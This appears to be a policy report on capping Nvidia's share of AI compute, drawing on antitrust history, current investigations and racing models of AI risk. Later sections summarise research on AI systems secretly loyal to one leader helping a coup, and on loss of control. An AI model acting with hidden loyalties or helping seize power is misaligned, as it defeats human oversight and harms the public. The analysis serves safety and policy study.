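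Merger law requires less proof. The Clayton Act forbids a purchase that may substantially reduce competition, even if the buyer has no monopoly, and the usual remedy is to make the buyer sell what it bought. The government can also sue decades after a purchase. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares it had bought some thirty years before the suit. A court might in principle make Nvidia sell Mellanox, the networking company it acquired in 2020, but merger law could not be used to reduce the market share Nvidia gained with processors it designed itself.

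### How judges have treated Google and Meta

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The government then asked him to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser. Mehta refused in September 2025, writing that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He banned exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

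AI was one of Mehta's reasons for caution. During the case, chatbots from well-funded companies had become a possible alternative to search. Nvidia's lawyers could make a similar argument about AMD and Google's TPUs. But Mehta was willing to make a monopolist hand over something its rivals needed, much as the 1956 orders did with patents and drawings. A judge who found against Nvidia would probably be more willing to open up its software interfaces than to limit its sales.

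The advertising case gave the government a better argument for divestiture. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its ad exchange, where publishers sell advertising space, to the software publishers use to manage that space. Unlike Chrome, the exchange the government wanted Google to sell was therefore part of the offence. At closing arguments that November, however, Brinkema worried that appeals could delay a sale for years, while rules on conduct could start much sooner. Delay would matter even more in a market growing as fast as AI compute.

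A market can also change so much that the government loses before the court considers remedies. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the commission had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and by then TikTok was a major competitor. If Nvidia's share slipped to 50% during a five-year case, the government could lose for the same reason, even if the company had broken the law when the case began.

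### Limits without a finding of wrongdoing

Texas voted for its 20% ceiling on power plants without accusing any company of misconduct. Britain's competition authority can go further and order a sale after studying a market, even if nobody has broken the law. It made BAA, which owned London's three largest airports, sell two of them and one in Scotland. The authority began its inquiry in 2007 and ordered the sales in 2009, and BAA completed the last sale in 2013.

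An American regulator would need a law that let it set a limit, and good evidence for the percentage it chose. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to limit how many of the country's subscribers one cable television company could serve. The commission chose 30%. An appeals court rejected its reasoning in 2001, and the commission set the same limit again in 2007. The court struck that down too in 2009, because the commission had not properly considered the growth of satellite television. If an agency chose 50% for AI chips because IBM once accepted 50%, a court would probably reject that limit as well.

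Courts give Congress more freedom to choose a number than they give an agency. Congress could write a law covering every company above a threshold, but naming Nvidia would be risky because the Constitution forbids legislation that punishes a particular party without trial. Congress could also require figures from rivals, as Texas does.

| Route | What it requires | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
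| Trial | Monopoly power and exclusion | Google search | Nearly five years to a remedy, before appeals |
| Consent | The company's agreement and a judge's approval | Kodak | Five months from draft complaint to decree |
| Consent | The same | IBM | Four years from complaint to decree |
| Regulator's market study | Harm to competition | BAA | Two years to an order, four more to finish the sales |
| Statute | A legislative majority | Texas power plants | Between two and three years from vote to start |

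### The inquiries into Nvidia

By early December 2026, competition authorities in the United States, France and China had been investigating Nvidia for years without announcing a final decision. They are known to be examining how Nvidia sells its chips and what it buys, but nobody has publicly proposed limiting its share.

The US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and its possible pressure on buyers. In October, officials were also asking whether buying Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models, would let Nvidia harm its rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In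 September, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department was examining whether Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology, instead of buying the company, to avoid a merger review.

The most serious allegation for Nvidia's chip business is that it offered customers larger allocations of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Officials are looking into this, according to *US Justice Department Questions Nvidia's Purchase of Hugging Face* (Bao, 2026). IBM tied cards to its tabulators in much the same way until 1936. If the allegation is true, the obvious remedy is to ban the practice, and a limit on Nvidia's share would need further justification. *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (LeMagIT, 2026) adds another possible ground for a lawsuit, Nvidia's financing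 of small cloud companies that buy its chips.

The antitrust investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and Bao notes that it may not lead to a lawsuit. The Justice Department is also conducting two separate investigations into chip smuggling. These concern the companies Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to DoNews' *US Justice Department Opens Several Investigations Involving Nvidia* (2026), which relays a report by Semafor. Nvidia received subpoenas in the smuggling investigation in late 2026, but as a witness, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). Export law could lead to penalties for smuggling, but it does not let the department limit Nvidia's market share.

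The main case in the European Union is in France, where investigators from the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the authority warned that the industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. In July 2026 its head of investigations said the inquiry was near its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The European Commission has reviewed at least one of Nvidia's acquisitions, the software company Run:ai, and approved it without conditions in December 2024.

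European law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and courts normally presume dominance at 50% of a market, so Nvidia's share would be less of an obstacle to a case there than in the United States. EU authorities can order structural remedies, but they are supposed to prefer rules on conduct if those would be equally effective.

China has gone furthest, at least formally. Its market regulator opened a case in December 2024 and nine months later reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law and the conditions attached to its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox. Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*, reports that the regulator had not published final conclusions two years after opening the case. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with American export controls, which stop it from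 selling its more powerful chips in China. If so, the case has little to do with whether Nvidia's rivals can compete.

### Why a company might agree

IBM gave up very little of what it cared about most. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) points out that the decree relied mainly on conduct rules and left IBM free to enter related businesses. AT&T got worse terms in the decree it signed on January 24, 1956, the day before IBM's. That decree confined AT&T to regulated communications and so kept it from selling computers. IBM stayed in the computer business without competition from one of the few companies large enough to challenge it.

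The decree did not protect IBM from private antitrust suits. The government had let IBM keep its service bureaus in a separate subsidiary. But in 1973, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, IBM handed them to the computer maker Control Data to settle a private suit and agreed to stay out of that business for six years.

Nvidia would find a share limit much harder to accept, because the limit would apply to its main product. In the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year, it earned about $111 billion from data-centre computing. If a 50% cap cut its share from 65% and rivals made up the difference, Nvidia would lose 23% of those sales, or about $26 billion. If it instead fought in court and lost, and customers proved it had overcharged them by 5%, triple damages on the same sales would be about $17 billion, and less in practice because American suits would not cover every sale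 abroad. The cap would also keep reducing Nvidia's sales every year. On those assumptions, Nvidia would be better off going to trial.

In a shortage, however, a cap on sales could raise Nvidia's revenue, so the government would have good reason to be suspicious if Nvidia readily agreed to one.

Nvidia has more to gain by trading promises about its conduct for something it wants. To complete its purchase of Mellanox, it accepted seven conditions in China, two of them confidential. The public ones included supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and keeping its products compatible with rival hardware. American officials could seek similar promises over Hugging Face, and perhaps a ban on tying in return for closing the wider investigation.

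### Forty-nine years from complaint to release

The card limit was a small part of the decree, and most of the rest had no expiry date. The US Department of Justice's July 1996 *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* gives the dates of the decree's last years.

| Event | Date | Years since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Government's complaint | January 1952 | 0 |
| Consent decree | January 1956 | 4 |
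| Sale of surplus card presses | August 1963 | 11½ |
| IBM asks the court to end the decree | June 1994 | 42½ |
| Court ends part of it | January 1996 | 44 |
| Government and IBM agree to phase out the rest | July 1996 | 44½ |
| Last rules due to end | July 2001 | 49½ |

If the government sued Nvidia in January 2027 and the case moved at the same pace as IBM's, a decree would come in 2031 and any sale in 2038. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, by 2031 it would be about 39 times as large as when the suit was filed. A negotiated order could come much sooner, as Kodak's did, but a company that expects its market to change in its favour has little reason to settle quickly.

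By the 1990s, some of the decree's rules had long been useless. The ban on forcing machine customers to buy IBM cards was still in force in 1996, when the government agreed to drop it because it no longer had any practical effect. Another rule required IBM to offer dealers the used computers it took in trade, at no more than a set price, for 60 days. IBM published the offers, but the U.S. Department of Justice found that the prices were generally too high to interest dealers, so the rule mostly kept used machines off the market for two months.

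Ending the decree was slow too. IBM filed its request in 1994 and waited seven years for complete release. Government lawyers interviewed more than 100 customers and dozens of competitors and reviewed well over 100,000 pages of documents. An AI order should therefore have an end date from the start. Since 1979 the Justice Department has generally limited its antitrust decrees to ten years, and even that is a long time for a product that changes every year or two.

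### An order written for one technology

IBM had stopped making tabulating machines many years before it asked to end the decree. It argued that the court should judge the decree only by the conduct and the market described in the 1952 complaint, which meant tabulating. On that view, the decree had no reason to continue because its original target had disappeared.

The US Department of Justice replied that the decree itself mattered more than the complaint. The parties had expressly included electronic computers in 1956 and had not made those rules depend on IBM's position in tabulators. The department cited *United States v. Armour*, a 1971 Supreme Court ruling that a judge must find the scope of a consent decree within its "four corners". A company that settles gives up its right to a trial in exchange for particular terms, so neither side can later broaden or narrow them. IBM had also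 obeyed the computer rules for nearly forty years and admitted that they still restricted it.

IBM had some grounds for complaining of unfairness, since no court had ever found that it monopolised computers. But IBM had agreed to the computer rules, and the government wanted them because by 1955 IBM was leasing its computers and refusing to sell them, as it had done with tabulators. The government's argument was stronger, though the same principle would have prevented it from extending the card limit to magnetic tape, disks or anything else that replaced cards, because the limit named only tabulating cards.

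How long a definition remains useful depends heavily on its wording. The decree defined electronic data-processing equipment so broadly that it still covered almost all of IBM's hardware and much of its software in 1995. Its definition of service bureau business was much narrower, covering "accounting, statistical and mathematical information" prepared for a fee, which left out word processing and standby computers for emergencies. In 1957 the government decided that work for the Office of Naval Research also fell outside the definition, because the navy reimbursed IBM's costs but paid no fee. By the mid-1990s IBM was the second-largest provider of computer services, and the rule applied to few of those services. An order that limited "graphics processors" could fail to cover Google's TPUs from the start. A definition such as "processors sold or used mainly to train or run AI models" should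 last longer, although its scope would be easier to dispute.

The government used the appeals court's 1995 Kodak ruling to decide which of IBM's duties should end. It read the ruling to mean that a decree no longer promotes competition in a market if ending it would be unlikely to let the company exercise market power there, meaning the ability to keep prices high without losing too many customers. IBM was not dominant in personal computers, and buyers could easily switch to other makes, so the rules for that market ended first, in January 1996. Large System/390 customers had programs they could not yet move to other machines. The government wanted to keep the rules protecting them for five more years, partly to limit IBM's remaining power and partly because customers and repair firms had invested in reliance on the decree. Users of the smaller AS/400 got four years, mainly because of such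 investments.

For AI chips, this test would depend on how easily Nvidia's customers could switch to other chips, as well as on its market share. Nvidia could fall to 45% of the market and still have power over customers whose programs run only on CUDA. If the government agrees to end the order, the judge mainly checks that the government's explanation is reasonable. If the government objects, the company has to prove that keeping the order would harm the public interest in competition. A new administration could therefore end an AI limit fairly easily, even if the company's market position had hardly changed.

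### Orders that stop at the border

The decree gave IBM few duties abroad. The card limit covered only American presses, and the main rule on foreign trade barred IBM from agreeing with competitors to divide markets or restrict American imports and exports. This limited reach abroad caused little trouble for cards, because American customers could buy them from American printers.

A similar limit on AI chips sold in the United States might not reduce Nvidia's worldwide share. Suppose the world buys 100 new units of computing power, 65 from Nvidia and 35 from its rivals, and Americans buy 70 of them. If Nvidia could supply only half of American purchases, it could sell 35 units in the United States and its other 30 abroad, while its rivals sold all 35 of theirs to Americans. Nvidia would still have 65 of the 100. Many customers would object to changing suppliers, but cloud companies could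 reduce the disruption by putting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and renting them to Americans.

A court could avoid this by counting Nvidia's sales worldwide. Nvidia is an American company, so it could not easily ignore the order. But American antitrust law covers conduct abroad only if it has a direct and substantial effect on American commerce, and lawyers would argue about how much a sale in Japan or France affects buyers in the United States. A court would have less power over TSMC, because an order generally binds only the parties and those who act with them. A judge could order Nvidia to release the packaging capacity it has booked in Taiwan, but could not simply tell TSMC which customer should get it.

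Orders from different countries can also conflict. China's conditions require Nvidia to supply Chinese customers fairly, while American rules restrict what it may send them. From April 2026 Nvidia could ask China to lift the conditions, but they remain binding until the regulator removes them. In December John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said that to get the Mellanox deal approved, Nvidia had also agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States. Stan reports that he did not identify the technology or say whether the promise was still in force. If Moolenaar is right, an American order to share or move that technology could force Nvidia to break its promise to China.

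Governments could try to agree on common rules. On December 4, 2026, French officials hosted a meeting in Paris of the G7 countries' competition authorities on the inputs AI depends on, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G7 includes the United States, where Nvidia, Google, AMD and Micron are based, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based.

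## Whether spreading compute more widely makes AI safer

The inquiries into Nvidia, like the 1956 card limit, are mainly about prices and customers' freedom to choose a supplier. People who want to spread AI compute more widely often have two other aims: to stop one company from gaining outsized political or military power, and to reduce the risk of accidents or of losing control of AI. Limiting one firm's share might help disperse power. But according to economic models published in 2026, it could make accidents more likely if it brought more developers into the race to develop AI.

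### What a 50% limit could achieve

To lower prices, a limit has to apply where customers have the fewest alternatives, which at present means chip design and TSMC's factories. Even there, the market's boundaries are unclear. In testimony to Congress, Chilson (2025) argued that treating each layer of the AI industry as a separate market misses competition between layers, such as OpenAI's reported plan to develop its own chips. European courts treat a 50% share as a sign of dominance, but prices don't change abruptly when a share falls from 51% to 49%.

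Political or military power depends on who directs the computing, so the limit would have to apply to hyperscalers and frontier developers. For that kind of power, a firm's lead over its nearest rival probably matters more than whether it has a majority. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that research speeds up with the square root of the compute a lab puts into it. On that assumption, a company with half the world's compute would advance about 2.2 times as fast as each of five rivals with a tenth. If a single rival had the other half, the company would have no lead, yet a 50% limit would treat both cases the same way.

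The risk of accidents depends on how many developers compete and what they do with their compute. A share limit only sets a minimum number of firms, which is two if the limit is 50% and four if it is 25%. It also doesn't restrict small developers, who can still train powerful models. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wants Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also exceeds certain levels of revenue or research spending. A developer could do that much computing in a year with about 160 H100 equivalents, less than 0.001% of those sold by the end of 2025.

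### From computing power to political power

The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) makes an early version of the argument about power. It argues that scarce compute adds to the economic and political power of companies that already dominate the technology industry. Sitaraman and Narechania made a similar case that year, pointing to lobbying and to a few companies' influence over the information people see. They proposed regulating AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

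*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) applies the argument to individual rights in the European Union. For example, unequal access to compute can restrict who can do scientific research. The paper proposes making sure that people can understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get a review. By that standard, two suppliers with half the market each could be as bad as one if customers cannot leave either.

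Some researchers worry about an outright seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, points out that coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check, especially if the systems were secretly loyal to one leader. Compute matters because it limits how many copies of a model can work at once. The report recommends rules against AI systems assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and oversight of the strongest systems by several independent groups.

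A 50% limit would be weak protection against a coup. OpenAI is probably the largest user of AI compute, and its share is far below 50%. Having much better models than anyone else would matter more to a small group there than having most of the chips. A government could also direct several companies at once. The trade publication Capacity reported that a proposed US licensing system for chips would give the government influence over major AI projects worldwide. Still, if several companies had comparable models, anyone trying to seize power would have to win over more people, and the companies that refused would have the means to resist.

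### More developers and a faster race

The idea that a reward for being first weakens the incentive to be careful goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

Gan's model shows how the number of companies could matter. It covers a "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab will accept a month's delay only if that reduces the industry's cumulative hazard, a measure of the total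 risk of catastrophe, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize is a fraction *π* of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the harm it would cause. The second grows with *N* because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from.

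| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) and set *κ* so that three labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so these percentages are not forecasts. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. The model also assigns each new lab its own full supply of compute, whereas a cap would divide up a limited supply.

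The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to representing a cap, because it divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn still find that more firms means more spending on speed, less on safety and a higher risk of disaster. Restricting resources can also raise the risk, because when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can lead them to spend enough on safety to reduce it. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, which is nearly the opposite of what a 50% limit is for.

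One reply to this objection is that limiting Nvidia would not necessarily add developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought fewer chips from Nvidia and more from AMD and Google, the same companies would still be racing. The objection is stronger against a limit on how many chips a company can own or use, because the chips it gave up could go to new developers.

Large gaps between competitors may be dangerous too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose the risky kind. If companies behave the same way, more equal access to compute could make those that are behind less reckless. But it could also produce a closer race, with more companies afraid of being overtaken. A game can also only roughly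 imitate a decision that puts a whole company at stake.

The effect also depends on which firm is ahead. Using an earlier model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can be harmful. A share limit holds back the leader regardless of its safety record.

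A rule that bound every developer would deal with racing more directly. In the main version of Gan's model, the best common pace is the same for two labs or ten, so with such a rule governments could spread compute widely without adding to the danger. Voluntary restraint achieves much less. If one of three labs slows to the common pace on its own, the other two only reduce the share of their compute they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would slow down if one firm made a convincing commitment.

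No such rule exists yet. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action can deter cooperation on safety, so companies may also be reluctant to agree on a pace among themselves. A government that used antitrust law to divide up compute would need to make clear that safety agreements were allowed.

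### Fewer companies to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the easiest part of AI to regulate. Only a few companies can make them, and governments can detect, count and withhold them much more easily than data or algorithms. A regulator could therefore keep a register of AI chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs.

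A limit on Nvidia would preserve most of this advantage. If AMD and Google designed more of the world's chips, a register would still need data from only a handful of designers, and TSMC would still make nearly all the chips. A limit on owners would make oversight harder. Moving 1 million H100e from one hyperscaler to new owners with 10,000 each would give the regulator 100 more owners to check.

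However, a supply chain that is easy to regulate is also easy to abuse. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and adding procedural safeguards. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the features that let governments control compute also let its owners exclude others. This makes a shared pool of compute both more necessary and harder to set up.

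### Foreign competitors

Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it could make the United States fall behind its competitors, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes. A limit on Nvidia's share could have that effect if its rivals couldn't fill the gap, since American developers would get fewer chips while Huawei kept supplying its customers. But the same paper shows that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they think falling behind would be worse.

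Corrigan replies that protecting today's leaders could itself put the United States at a disadvantage, because American export controls give China a strong reason to look for disruptive inventions. The United States also has some room to slow down, since Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models and methods available to copy or steal would be less advanced. This argument supports limits on the pace of development better than it supports limits on market share. If a cap created more well-supplied American developers, foreign rivals would have more companies to steal from.

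### Compute quotas and the alternatives

No published proposal appears to specify the maximum share of AI compute one company may have. The closest is a sentence in *LLM Harms* (2025), which attributes to antitrust scholars the idea of "compute quotas" modelled on spectrum caps. From the mid-1990s until 2003, American regulators limited how much radio spectrum a mobile phone company could hold in any one area, at first to 45 megahertz, or about a quarter of the amount set aside for such services. The total was fixed and regulators knew every company's share because they had issued the licences, but neither is true of AI compute.

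The table compares a share limit with the main alternatives.

| Policy | Prices and choice | Concentration of power | Accidents and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% limit on one firm's share | Helps if rivals can expand | Little effect on owners or users at present | Could intensify racing |
| Equal-access rules | Help directly | Protect customers but leave ownership unchanged | Could supply more racing developers |
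| Separating cloud and model businesses | Stops cloud companies favouring their own models | Helps against firms that have both | Unclear |
| Public compute | Adds a supplier | Moves some power to governments | Helps if the public project puts safety first |
| Limits on training or research | Could slow the arrival of better models | Depend on a powerful regulator | Most direct |

**Access rules** are closest to the 1956 orders that helped new card makers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says authorities may need to intervene when exclusive contracts keep rivals from getting chips or compute. Such rules can worsen the race between AI developers by giving more of them compute, but a regulator can attach safety conditions. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are, as banks must, and to check that model developers have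 safety measures in place.

**Separation** would stop a company from both running a cloud and building models on it. Google would have to choose between its data centres and DeepMind, even though a 50% limit would not affect it. Separation addresses concerns about power better than a share limit does, because it targets firms that control both the machines and the models. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* makes a related case for unwinding the stakes that large AI companies hold in one another, so that one company's failure is less likely to cause the others to fail. Neither measure would necessarily change the number of developers in the race.

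**Public compute** could mean two different things. Sitaraman and Narechania want a public cloud that developers could use instead of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which would lower prices but might bring more developers into the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a government project that develops AI itself and puts safety ahead of speed, which in their model can make private firms more cautious. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The joint project would reduce racing among the partners, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power.

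**Limits on training** apply no matter how many companies there are. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap on the computation used for any one neural network. The AI Futures Project would instead regulate how each company divides its compute. In one of its options, at least 70% would have to serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research with published results, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. A company could comply without knowing anything about its rivals' chips, and more of its compute would be available to paying customers.

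A rule limiting the share of compute that each developer puts into capability research would slow the race but leave the balance of power unchanged. If one company had 80% of the world's AI compute and every developer put 5% of its own compute into capability research, that company would still have four times as much research compute as all the others combined.
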